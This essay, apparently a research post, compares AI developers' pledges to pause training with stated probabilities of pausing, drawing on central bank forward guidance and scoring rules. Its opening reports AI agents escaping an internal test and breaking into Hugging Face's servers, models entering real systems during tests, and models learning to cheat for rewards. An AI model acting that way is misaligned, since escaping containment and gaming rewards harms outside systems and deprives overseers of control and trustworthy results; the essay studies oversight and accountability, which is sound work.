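In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, inside OpenAI. Anthropic then found three incidents in which its own models had entered real computer systems during tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another.

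Both companies responded by stopping some work, mostly reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI describes its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
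|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Many Astra workloads that did not yet meet new security rules | Until OpenAI moves them to safer systems |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability on unreleased models, and briefly its own | Until it had new safeguards in place |
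| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, and longer for some environments |

Neither company stopped all training. OpenAI continued with smaller runs, and some Astra training met the new rules and went on.

Outsiders also learned about much of this late. OpenAI announced its two-week pause after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its own on 31 August, when most of the affected training had resumed. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Judging by the dates, some of its training was probably paused at the time. Anthropic may have meant only that it saw no reason for a general slowdown, but anyone estimating its behavior from that statement would have wrongly concluded that it wasn't pausing any training.

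Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, long before the incidents. It had found that models were learning to cheat for rewards faster than its reviewers could fix the problem. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. Training may have continued on the existing environments, so whether the freeze counts as a pause depends on the definition.

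*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. It also quotes an account widely believed to belong to an OpenAI researcher, whose owner hoped that next time companies would act before they lost control of anything. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had already signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

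### Was OpenAI keeping a promise?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, calls its highest level of danger "Critical". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI pledged to halt further development of a model that reached this level in hacking until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might meet this condition.

Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more loosely on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. This is probably the clearest case so far of a leading developer acting on a pledge. But OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped only its less secure parts, which falls short of the halt described in 2025. One possible defense is that OpenAI had not established that Astra had reached the Critical level, but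 had only failed to rule it out.

The cause of the slowdown is also unclear. OpenAI cited both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra took no part. Some of the work therefore stopped in response to the trigger, but some might have stopped without it. Counting the whole episode as evidence of OpenAI's resolve would give the company too much credit.

Suppose OpenAI had published three estimates in January: a 20% chance that a model might reach the Critical level during 2026, a 90% chance that it would then stop some of the work on that model, and a 30% chance that it would stop all of it. Readers would have known that OpenAI considered a partial stop much more likely than the full stop in its framework. In August, they could have judged whether OpenAI had done what it expected to do, instead of arguing about what "halt" meant.

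OpenAI's pledge also has a condition about competitors. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor.

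OpenAI's commitment holds unless there is good evidence that a competitor is careless. Anthropic commits to delay only if there is good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are careful. When nobody knows much about the competitors, as is usually the case, only OpenAI is bound. This makes OpenAI's pledge stronger, although a company that wanted to use the exception might find the evidence fairly easy to produce.

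### Google DeepMind's alternatives to stopping

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser about what happens if safeguards aren't ready in time. In the first version, from May 2024, the company wrote that it would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. It could therefore have kept this pledge by adding tests, without pausing deployment or development.

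In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. The company already carried out safety reviews before releasing models with certain dangerous abilities, and in September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. This gave it another chance to hold a model back, but only after training it.

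By Nolan's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed a pause in training by early September 2026. Google DeepMind may have seen no need for one, or may have chosen other measures. Its framework allows for both, so outsiders can infer very little from its silence about how willing it is to pause. If Google DeepMind had stated a probability that it would stop rather than run more tests, outsiders would have learned far more than they would have from a similar statement by OpenAI.

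### "We would stop"

In his November essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, so Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition had been met.

A model can cross an ordinary threshold without the company noticing. This promise avoids that weakness, because a company normally knows what its leaders believe. But outsiders don't, and if Anthropic carried on after a serious accident, it could say that it still thought safe AI was possible. It would be almost impossible to show that the company had broken its promise.

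The belief is also very hard to disprove. Repeated failures might show that Anthropic hadn't yet built AI safely, or couldn't at its current speed, without showing that nobody could. "We" could mean Amodei, the board or most of the staff, who might not change their minds at the same time.

Amodei's own estimates of the danger give a rough limit on the chance of this trigger. RogerDearnaley's comment puts Amodei's stated chance of catastrophe from AI at about 15–25%. Suppose, generously, that he gives a 20% chance that AI cannot be built safely, and that "coming to believe" it means raising that figure to at least 80%.

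A rational person can't expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction, so the average of the figures Amodei might hold later must equal the 20% he holds now. If x is the chance that he reaches 80%, then:

> 0.80 × x ≤ 0.20, so x ≤ 0.25

The trigger therefore has at most a 25% chance of occurring, and the chance is that high only if anything else he might learn would remove his doubts completely. If the other outcomes left his doubts at 15% on average, the chance would be about 8%.

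So even if Anthropic were certain to stop once it held this belief, the promise would probably add only a few percentage points to its total chance of pausing. The promise can still be sincere, since a person who thinks a project can succeed should expect to keep thinking so. But the sentence reads like strong reassurance, and a stated probability would have shown how unlikely the company thinks the promise is to apply.

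Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful work can make the risks acceptable, because only this could justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to raise its standards. If that is right, abandoning the belief would remove much of the company's reason to exist. Its leaders would then have a strong motive to interpret bad news hopefully, and the trigger for a pause would be less likely to be met than their honest estimates of the danger imply.

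### The delay of November 2026

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He explained that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time," and said the delay did not follow any incident or any credible concern that one had occurred. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

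According to the essay, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Nothing in Appendix A appears to have required the training delay. Anthropic declared on 10 November that its research threshold had been met, and Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described this as activating part of the company's scaling policy. But a duty to delay also required clear evidence about competitors, and Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that Anthropic had no clear lead. The delay was therefore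 an untriggered pause, and it came nine months after the company withdrew its broader promise.

Anthropic's 2023 policy might have required the pause, though. Amodei said the next model needed better safeguards than the company had, which is close to the situation the old commitment covered. Anthropic had dropped its duty to stop in such a case but then stopped anyway, at least for six weeks. This suggests that its willingness to pause does not depend entirely on its promises, although a voluntary pause is also easier to end.

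Readers of the July policy would have had no particular reason to expect this delay. A stated total probability of pausing might have prepared them for it, but only if the definition of a pause had been broad enough, such as "a delay of at least a month to any major training run." A definition such as "a stop of at least three months in training new models" would have excluded the delay unless Anthropic extended it into February or later.

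Two commenters on StanislavKrym's post doubted that the delay was real. Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The company had in fact released new models on 9 November. Heather A. Cam pointed out that the delay would end around when the new US Congress took its seats, and worried that the announcement was "a fake out".

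Other commenters disagreed. Jacob Young thought that somebody inside Anthropic would expose such a deception, and Afterimage thought that the company would not sacrifice its reputation for so small a gain. RogerDearnaley noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work, which is a bigger commitment than an announcement.

The argument about whistleblowers works best against an outright lie. If Anthropic had planned a four-week gap and extended it to six for security reasons, its staff might see nothing to report, although the public would overestimate the sacrifice. The movement of researchers is better evidence that Anthropic takes the safety work seriously, but it doesn't show when pretraining would otherwise have begun.

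How much a reader should believe the announcement depends on how likely Anthropic is to call an ordinary gap a safety delay. A reader might start with even odds between the two and assume that Anthropic would certainly announce a real safety delay. If Anthropic would also call one in four ordinary gaps a safety delay, the announcement raises the chance that the delay is real to 80%. If it would do so for three in four, the chance rises only to 57%. A training schedule published in October would have been more useful than either estimate.

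Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a real sacrifice, and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances that outsiders can't see leave it no choice. A delay the company had to make anyway, for instance because its security systems weren't finished, would be poor evidence of how it would behave when it could choose whether to stop.

### What forecasters had expected

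By October 2025, the Metaculus forecast that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would pause training for safety before 2026 had fallen to about 0.1%. The question covered only a pause in *all* training runs above a certain size. Less than a year later, two of the three companies had announced that they had stopped some training, which does not necessarily mean the forecast was wrong.

None of the companies announced such a pause in 2026. OpenAI came closest in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run but continued with smaller ones. A generous judge might have counted that as a pause. Anthropic's delay in November affected only one model's pretraining.

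The forecast also had less than three months left to run. At a steady rate, 0.1% over ten weeks is about 0.5% a year. That is still very low, but the forecast didn't estimate the chance that a developer would ever stop, or the chance that one would stop in 2026, when the models were more capable and some had broken into other companies' computers.

Readers also couldn't infer from the number how likely forecasters thought the companies were to keep their pledges. If forecasters saw a 1% chance that a reason for such a pause would arise before the deadline, they were implying that the companies would act on it at most 10% of the time, but if they saw a 0.1% chance, they could have been certain that every company would keep its word. The forecast was therefore equally compatible with complete trust and almost no trust in Anthropic's original promise, which was still in force in October 2025.

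## Central banks as a test of both kinds of statement

Central banks have much more experience than AI companies with both kinds of statement, and anyone can compare what a bank said with what it later did. Every few weeks a central bank sets a short-term interest rate, which affects what households and companies pay to borrow. Borrowers also care about next year's rate, so many central banks say in advance what they are likely to do, a practice economists call forward guidance. Sometimes a bank says it will keep the rate low until a condition is met, such as unemployment falling to a stated level. Sometimes it gives a self-forecast, an estimate of its own rate in one, two or three years.

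### Odyssean and Delphic guidance

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut its interest rate almost to zero and could go no lower. It could still reduce longer-term borrowing costs by persuading people that the rate would stay low. In January 2012 it said it expected exceptionally low rates until at least "late 2014".

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, point out that this could mean two things. The Fed might have been forecasting that the economy would be weak enough to warrant low rates until late 2014. They call this Delphic guidance, after the oracle at Delphi. Or the Fed might have been promising to keep rates low even if the economy recovered sooner. They call this Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens' song.

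A company deciding whether to hire would see the forecast as bad news and the promise as good news, yet the Fed used the same words for both. Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, attended the Fed's rate-setting meetings, and a footnote says it may be tempting just to ask him.

An Odyssean promise to keep interest rates low is hard to keep for much the same reason that Kavka's toxin is hard to drink. The benefit comes early, when the promise encourages people to borrow and spend. Once the economy has recovered, the bank starts to worry about inflation and would rather raise rates, and only concern for its reputation holds it to the promise.

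Campbell and colleagues then looked at how people had understood the Fed. They used market prices on the days of Fed statements from 1990 to mid-2007 to separate surprises about the current rate from surprises about its future path. When a statement raised the rate investors expected in a year's time by one percentage point, the yield on two-year government bonds rose by about 0.7 points and the ten-year yield by nearly 0.6. The effects were at least as large between August 2007 and December 2011, excluding one unusual announcement in March 2009.

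The Fed's words clearly mattered to investors, but that doesn't show whether investors took them as promises or forecasts. The paper looks for evidence in a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasters. If the Fed announces higher rates and reveals nothing new about the economy, forecasters should expect more unemployment. But between 1994 and 2007, a one-point rise in the expected path of interest rates went with a fall of 0.16 to 0.19 points in their unemployment forecasts for the next three quarters. They seem to have assumed that the Fed had seen signs of a stronger economy, which means they treated its statements as at least partly Delphic. However, the Fed's statements explained only a few percent of the changes in these forecasts, and the estimates for the years after 2007 are too imprecise to support a conclusion.

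The paper's other test uses a formula that sets the interest rate from past rates, unemployment and inflation. From 1996 to mid-2007, the rate investors expected a year ahead typically differed from the formula by only 0.09 points. When the Fed departed from its usual behavior, it had communicated about 80% of the departure (measured by variance) at least a quarter in advance. Campbell and colleagues note that such predictability need not reflect a commitment but is "observationally equivalent to one". Someone who always does what they said they would do may be keeping promises or may be good at predicting their own behavior, and for many purposes outsiders don't need to know which.

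Three of the four economists returned to the question with Leonardo Melosi in *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). They estimate that simply following a rule would have produced better results in the first years after the crisis than the Fed's guidance did. From late 2011, when the Fed began naming dates, its Odyssean guidance appears to have helped the economy. They also attribute the forecasters' odd reactions entirely to Delphic guidance. By these estimates, the Fed was giving both kinds of guidance at once, and the public had to work out how much was of each kind.

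### The Federal Reserve's 6.5% threshold

In August 2011 the Fed expected no interest rate rise before mid-2013, and it later extended this to late 2014 and then to mid-2015, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains* recounts. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, came to think that dates were a poor way to communicate. "No one understood why we made changes," he said, according to Fox Business' *Bernanke Worried About ‘Fiscal Cliff’*, because nobody could see how policy was linked to the data. If an AI company raised its stated chance of pausing from 30% to 40% without explanation, its readers would not understand why either.

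In December 2012 the Fed therefore replaced the date with conditions. The Federal Reserve (2012) said it expected to keep its rate near zero "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5%, its own projection of inflation one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and longer-term expectations of inflation remained "well anchored". Evans had proposed a similar rule in 2011, with thresholds of 7% for unemployment and 3% for expected inflation.

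Bernanke saw another advantage in stating conditions for a rate rise. If the economy worsened, investors would expect the rise to come later, and market interest rates would fall without the Fed having to announce anything.

Unemployment was then about 7.8%. According to the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2013), most officials expected it to be 6.8–7.3% at the end of 2014 and 6.0–6.6% a year later, so they thought it would reach the threshold in 2015.

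The statement reads more like a forecast than a promise. The Fed wrote that it "currently anticipates" that low rates would be appropriate, and said the thresholds were consistent with its earlier date. The press made it sound firmer. Appelbaum (2012), in *Fed ties rates to joblessness; 6.5% is target*, reported that the Fed "planned to continue suppressing interest rates" while unemployment remained above that level. The word "target" in the headline was also wrong, since the Fed wasn't trying to stop at 6.5%. Bernanke had to explain repeatedly that the conditions were "thresholds, not triggers", as one *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* records. He meant that meeting them would not automatically bring about a rate rise.

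Unemployment fell much faster than the officials had projected. In December 2013 Bernanke said the federal funds rate would probably stay near zero "well past" the time unemployment fell below 6.5%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke’s Press Conference* (2013). Janet Yellen, who became chair in February 2014, told lawmakers that month that the unemployment rate alone was not an adequate gauge of the economy.

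On 19 March the Federal Reserve (2014) dropped the thresholds. It said it would now consider "a wide range of information", including measures of the labor market and inflation, and that its intentions had not changed. Committee member Narayana Kocherlakota voted against the statement because he believed the new wording weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to raise inflation back to 2% and created uncertainty about policy. Six weeks later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2014) reported 6.3% unemployment for April.

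The Fed didn't raise its rate for another 19 months. When it did, on 16 December 2015, unemployment was roughly 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *FOMC Boosts Funds Rate by a Quarter Point* (2015).

If the guidance of 2012 was a promise, the Fed kept it, because it did not raise the rate while unemployment was above 6.5%. But the promise was easy to keep, since inflation was below 2% throughout and only five of the 19 officials in December 2012 favored a rise before 2015. An Odyssean promise is one the bank will later want to break, and most Fed officials seem never to have wanted to break this one. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what the Fed would have done if inflation had been 2.4% and rising.

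### The Bank of England's 7% threshold

The Bank of England (2013) used firmer language when it announced its own threshold in August 2013. Its Monetary Policy Committee "intends not to raise" its rate, then 0.5%, at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The Bank also listed three "knockouts", any of which would end the guidance early:

- the committee thought it more likely than not that inflation would be 2.5% or higher in 18 to 24 months
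- medium-term expectations of inflation were no longer "sufficiently well anchored"
- a separate committee of the Bank judged that low rates seriously threatened financial stability and that regulators could not contain the threat.

A knockout would not necessarily lead to a rate rise. It would only free the committee to decide.

The Bank also published the probability that its threshold would be met, which no AI developer has done with a pledge to pause. Unemployment was 7.8%, and the Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2013) gave it an equal chance of reaching 7% before or after the third quarter of 2016. A chart showed the cumulative probability for every quarter until then. Another showed a less than 50% chance that inflation would be high enough to trigger the first knockout.

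But the Bank did not forecast its own decisions. Its projections assumed that the rate would stay at 0.5% for three years, which it explained was only a convenient reference point and not the path it thought most likely. In the terms used for AI companies, the Bank published the probability of the trigger but not what it would do afterwards.

Unemployment then fell much faster than the committee had expected. The Bank had expected it to stay above 7.5% for the rest of 2013, but it was 7.4% in the three months to October and 7.1% in the three months to November. By November the Bank put the chance of it reaching 7% by the end of 2014 at two in five. Unemployment fell below 7% in February 2014 (Bank of England, 2014), about two and a half years before the date by which the Bank had given even odds of that happening. Companies had hired almost half a million more people while output per worker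 barely grew. In August the Bank had named productivity as the main uncertainty, but had expected it to recover.

One early fall to 7% doesn't prove that "50% by 2016" was a bad estimate, since that estimate allows some chance of a much earlier fall. Some readers ignored the probability. City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported that in August the Bank had predicted unemployment would stay above 7% until summer 2016, although the Bank had said it didn't know whether the fall was more likely before or after that date. A company that published a 30% chance of pausing could expect some newspapers to report that it didn't plan to pause.

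Mark Carney, the Bank's governor, called the threshold a "way station" where the committee would reassess its policy, according to City A.M.'s *Bank of England plays down faster fall in unemployment says Capital Economics*. The committee did so in February 2014 and issued new guidance without an unemployment threshold. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (2014) estimated that the economy still had spare capacity worth 1–1.5% of GDP, more of which could be absorbed before the rate needed to rise. Later increases would be gradual and would probably leave the rate well below its pre-crisis average of 5%.

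The next change in the rate was a cut, to 0.25% in August 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The first rise came in November 2017, whereas outside forecasters surveyed by the Bank in July 2013 had on average expected one by the third quarter of 2015.

Professional economists seem to have understood fairly well that reaching 7% would not cause a rise. Between the autumn of 2013 and late January 2014, those polled by Reuters brought forward their expected date for the threshold by about 18 months, to early 2014, but their date for the first rise by only six months, to the second quarter of 2015. The expected gap grew from about one quarter to five. Because the Bank had separated the condition from the decision, outsiders could revise their expectations of one without revising the other equally, which would have been harder if the Bank had given only a date.

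Most other people were less sure what the Bank meant. It reported three surveys on the guidance:

| | Markit survey of companies (231) | Bank's own survey of companies (1,574) | GfK NOP survey of households (973) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out the guidance from a list | About 75% | 90% | About 20% |
| Now expected the rate to stay low for longer | 45% | 47% | 23% |
| Now expected a rise sooner | 14% | 19% | 13% |

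Some companies and households thus took a statement meant to reassure them that rates would stay low as a sign that rates would rise sooner. They may have reasoned that a bank that names a condition for raising rates must be thinking about raising them. The company surveys were voluntary, so the companies that responded may have been better informed than most. An AI company's pledge to pause could have a similar effect if readers took it to mean that the company expected its models to become dangerous soon.

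Both banks used unemployment as a proxy for the amount of unused capacity in the economy, which is harder to measure. The Bank of England chose it because it is less volatile than some alternatives, rarely needs large revisions, and is widely understood. In both countries, unemployment was measured accurately but reached the threshold before the bank thought the unused capacity was gone. Both banks replaced their thresholds just as unemployment approached them, and AI companies have likewise replaced some of their own thresholds when they were close to reaching them.

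### Forecasts of the bank's own rate

New Zealand's central bank has published a path for its own interest rate since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's, the Riksbank, since 2007. The Riksbank has long insisted that its path is a forecast and not a promise. In February 2022 the path showed no rise until the second half of 2024. Eleven weeks later, with inflation much higher than it had expected, the Riksbank raised its rate from zero to 0.25%, and by the end of the year the rate was 2.5%. The forecast was badly wrong, but the Riksbank did not break its word by raising the rate early, because it had never promised to follow the path.

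Like a company's total probability of pausing, a rate path combines what the bank expects to happen with how it expects to respond. But these banks also publish their forecasts for inflation and growth, so readers can at least partly separate the two.

The Fed's version is a set of projections known as the "dots". Each dot shows the interest rate that one official considers appropriate, given that official's own view of the economy. An official who expects to be outvoted still reports the rate they would choose, so the dots are not quite forecasts of what the Fed will do. People usually read them as forecasts, though, and their record as forecasts is mixed.

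| Date of projection | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 13 of 19 officials put the first rise in 2015 | December 2015 |
| December 2012 | 12 of 19 put the rate at 1% or less at the end of 2015 | 0.25–0.50% |
| December 2015 | A rate of 1.4% at the end of 2016 | 0.50–0.75% |

The last of these, reported by ABA Banking Journal, implied four quarter-point rises in 2016. The Fed made one.

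The first projection was accurate partly by luck. Most of the officials who expected a late rise thought the rate should stay near zero until unemployment reached 6.5%, which they projected would happen in 2015. Unemployment reached that level in spring 2014, and the Fed then waited until it was about 5%. The officials misjudged both the economy and their own response to it, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Someone who checked only the date would have concluded that the officials understood themselves very well. An AI company's total probability of pausing could look accurate for the same reason, if the company expected the trigger to occur later than it did and overestimated its own resolve.

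The officials' error about unemployment was not unusual. Unemployment was 1.0 to 1.6 points below the range that most of them had given. The Fed had published a table of past forecasting errors with the projections, and the table implied about a 70% chance that unemployment three years ahead would be within 1.9 points of the forecast. The table covered growth, unemployment and prices but not the Fed's own interest rate, so readers had no similar guide to how far off the officials' interest rate projections might be.

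Fed officials have tried to stop people from treating the dots as commitments. In March 2014 Yellen told reporters that the dots were less important than the committee's statement and that "these dots are going to move up and down". ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Changes Interest Rate Policy Linking to Wider Data Range* (2014) reports that share and bond prices fell anyway, because more officials now expected a rate of at least 1% by the end of 2015 and 2.25% a year later. Both figures turned out to be too high. Investors had learned something from the dots, but they could have reacted the same way to a promise or to a forecast they trusted. Campbell and colleagues' survey evidence suggests that professionals treated the Fed's statements largely as information about the economy.

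When a central bank makes a forecast, it also has to allow for the effect of its own statements. A company would face the same fixed-point problem in forecasting its own actions. The Bank of England's growth forecast of August 2013 was higher partly because the Bank assumed that the guidance it published the same day would make low rates more effective.

### How far the comparison goes

The two central banks promised not to act until unemployment fell to a certain level, whereas an AI company promises to act once its models reach a certain level. When unemployment reached the threshold, both banks carried on as before, which their guidance allowed, but an AI company that did the same would be breaking its pledge. The banks' good record of keeping to their thresholds is therefore weak evidence of whether an institution will do something against its own interests when a condition is met.

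Following through is also easier for a central bank than for an AI developer. A central bank has no competitor that will take its customers if it waits another year, and its legal mandate usually favors the same action as its guidance. The commitment Anthropic withdrew in February 2026 would have required the company to stop work while its rivals continued.

Measurement was also much easier for the central banks. On 2 May 2014, an agency that doesn't set interest rates published figures showing that US unemployment had fallen to 6.3%. AI companies mostly run the tests that determine whether their own models have crossed a threshold. The central banks did have some discretion, because the inflation conditions depended on their own projections and judgments. If the Bank of England had wanted to escape its guidance, it could have raised its estimate of the chance that future inflation would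 be 2.5% or more from one in three to just over one in two. But it would have had to defend that estimate to economists with access to nearly the same data, whereas outsiders who doubt an AI company's test results often can't see them.

The Fed's committee also decides on rates regularly, normally at eight meetings a year, so economists can compare its words with its actions over dozens of meetings and grade a long series of its forecasts. Outsiders have only a few AI pauses to study, most of them partial.

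An outsider who has no idea how reliable an institution is might start by treating every figure from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the institution then keeps two pledges out of two, the outsider's estimate of its reliability rises to 75%, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below 37%. After 40 out of 40, the estimate is about 98%, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below 93%. This calculation exaggerates what can be learned from a central bank, because 40 meetings at which nobody wanted to raise rates are not 40 separate tests. Two pauses that each seriously hurt a company's business could be better evidence of resolve than all 40 meetings.

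## How each statement can be checked and enforced

A company breaks a pledge to pause if the trigger occurs and it continues the work. It can't break a forecast of a 30% chance of pausing in the same way, and one outcome can't show that the estimate was poor.

Outsiders can check a pledge only if they know what the company's models could do and how the company responded. To check a forecast, they need either many forecasts with known outcomes or some way of finding out what the company really believed.

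### Catching a broken pledge

Outsiders can show that a company has broken its pledge only if the pledge has a public trigger, an independent party to measure whether the trigger has been met, a deadline, and a rule on how the pledge can be revised.

| Missing element | What the company can say |
|---|---|
| A public trigger that outsiders can apply | "That isn't what we meant by the threshold." |
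| An independent measurer | "Our tests didn't show a crossing." |
| A deadline for the pause to begin | "We are still preparing to stop." |
| A rule on when the pledge can change | "That version no longer applies." |

Even an independent evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR 2026). METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

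Painter, METR's policy director, had expected this problem. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) said it was becoming harder to show through tests that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and suggested that some triggers might have to depend on other evidence, such as how much a company's researchers use AI, or reports of incidents. Outsiders can sometimes observe an incident for themselves, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. But a pause triggered by an incident comes after something has gone wrong.

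Exceptions make a breach harder to prove. Anthropic's original promise to pause had an exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund call it an "escape clause". In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

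Painter wanted companies to spell out their duties under such clauses, including what counts as arguing for government intervention. Otherwise, a company could send one letter to a senator and say it had met its duties.

A pledge can also discourage a company from checking whether its trigger has been met. Anthropic's old policy required very costly safeguards, or even a pause, if a threshold was crossed. Williams and Freund report that this gave the company an incentive not to declare a crossing, and that this was one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. The more a company would lose by pausing, the less outsiders should rely on it to announce that its trigger has been met.

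### Scoring a 30% forecast

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

| Stated chance of a pause | Score if the company pauses | Score if it doesn't |
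|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 30% and says so expects an average score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If they say 10% or 50% instead, they expect 0.25, which is worse.

A single score is weak evidence, though. Suppose an outsider thinks the true chance of a pause is either 10% or 30%. The company had a 90% chance of not pausing under the first figure and 70% under the second, so if it doesn't pause, the result favors 10% by only 9 to 7. An outsider who started with even odds would then be 56% confident that 10% was right. Ten independent non-pauses would favor 10% by (9/7)¹⁰, or about 12 to 1. But a pause favors 30% by 3 to 1, so nine non-pauses and one pause would favor 10% by only about 3 to 1.

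It would be hard to collect ten independent outcomes from one company. At one forecast a year, it would take a decade, and by then the company might have different directors and very different models. Monthly forecasts wouldn't help if they all had the same deadline, because one outcome would settle them all. Yearly outcomes may not be independent either. If the company will pause only when its rivals agree to stop, and they refuse for ten years running, the ten non-pauses mostly reflect a single fact about the rivals. If that fact settled every case, the odds would stay at 9 to 7. Pooling forecasts from ten companies has the same weakness, because each may be waiting for the others.

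Unlike a meteorologist, who can't control the weather, a company that forecasts whether it will pause can make its forecast come true. It could announce a 0% chance of pausing, carry on, and get a perfect Brier score, which measures forecast accuracy. Or it could announce 30% every year and pause for two weeks in three years out of ten, so that its forecasts looked well calibrated. No sensible board would risk a catastrophe to improve a Brier score, but outsiders could still mistake the company's control over the outcome for good judgment. Setting a minimum length for a pause would make the forecasts harder to manipulate with short pauses.

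### Forecasts that count only if the trigger occurs

A company could instead state an 80% chance that it will pause if the trigger occurs. If the trigger occurs, this forecast scores 0.04 if the company pauses and 0.64 if it does not. If the trigger never occurs, the forecast is not scored.

For example, the imaginary companies Alder and Birch both announced a 30% chance of pausing. Alder thought the trigger was unlikely but was certain to pause if it occurred, while Birch thought the trigger was very likely but had only a one-in-three chance of pausing in response. Suppose the trigger occurs at both companies and neither pauses.

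| Forecast | Alder's figure and score | Birch's figure and score |
|---|---|---|
| Total chance of a pause | 30%, scoring 0.09 | 30%, scoring 0.09 |
| Chance of the trigger | 30%, scoring 0.49 | 90%, scoring 0.01 |
| Chance of a pause if the trigger occurs | 100%, scoring 1.00 | 33%, scoring 0.11 |

Both companies get the same respectable total score, even though Alder has just done something it said it would certainly not do, which shows up only in the forecast of resolve.

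A conditional forecast can be scored only if its trigger occurs; otherwise it is void. If the trigger has a 10% chance of occurring each year, outsiders will wait ten years on average for one score. A company that decides whether the trigger has occurred can also avoid a bad score by never declaring that it has. A conditional forecast therefore needs an independent measurer as much as a pledge does.

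A void forecast works like Bruno de Finetti's called-off bet, in which the buyer gets the stake back if the condition fails. De Finetti used such bets to show how a conditional probability must be consistent with unconditional ones. Suppose a company gives a 50% chance that the trigger occurs, a 30% chance that the trigger occurs and it pauses, and a resolve of 80%. Based on its stated resolve, $80 is a fair price for a called-off ticket that pays $100 if the company pauses after the trigger.

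An outsider can copy that ticket with two simpler ones:

- a ticket that pays $100 if the trigger occurs and the company pauses, which the company's figures make worth $30
- a ticket that pays $80 if the trigger does not occur, which they make worth $40.

Together these pay the same as the called-off ticket in every case, but they cost $70. The outsider could buy the pair from the company, sell it the called-off ticket for $80, and keep $10 whatever happened. To prevent this, the called-off ticket's price x must satisfy x = 30 + 0.5x, so x is $60 and the company's resolve should be 60%. The usual formula for a conditional probability gives the same answer, 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

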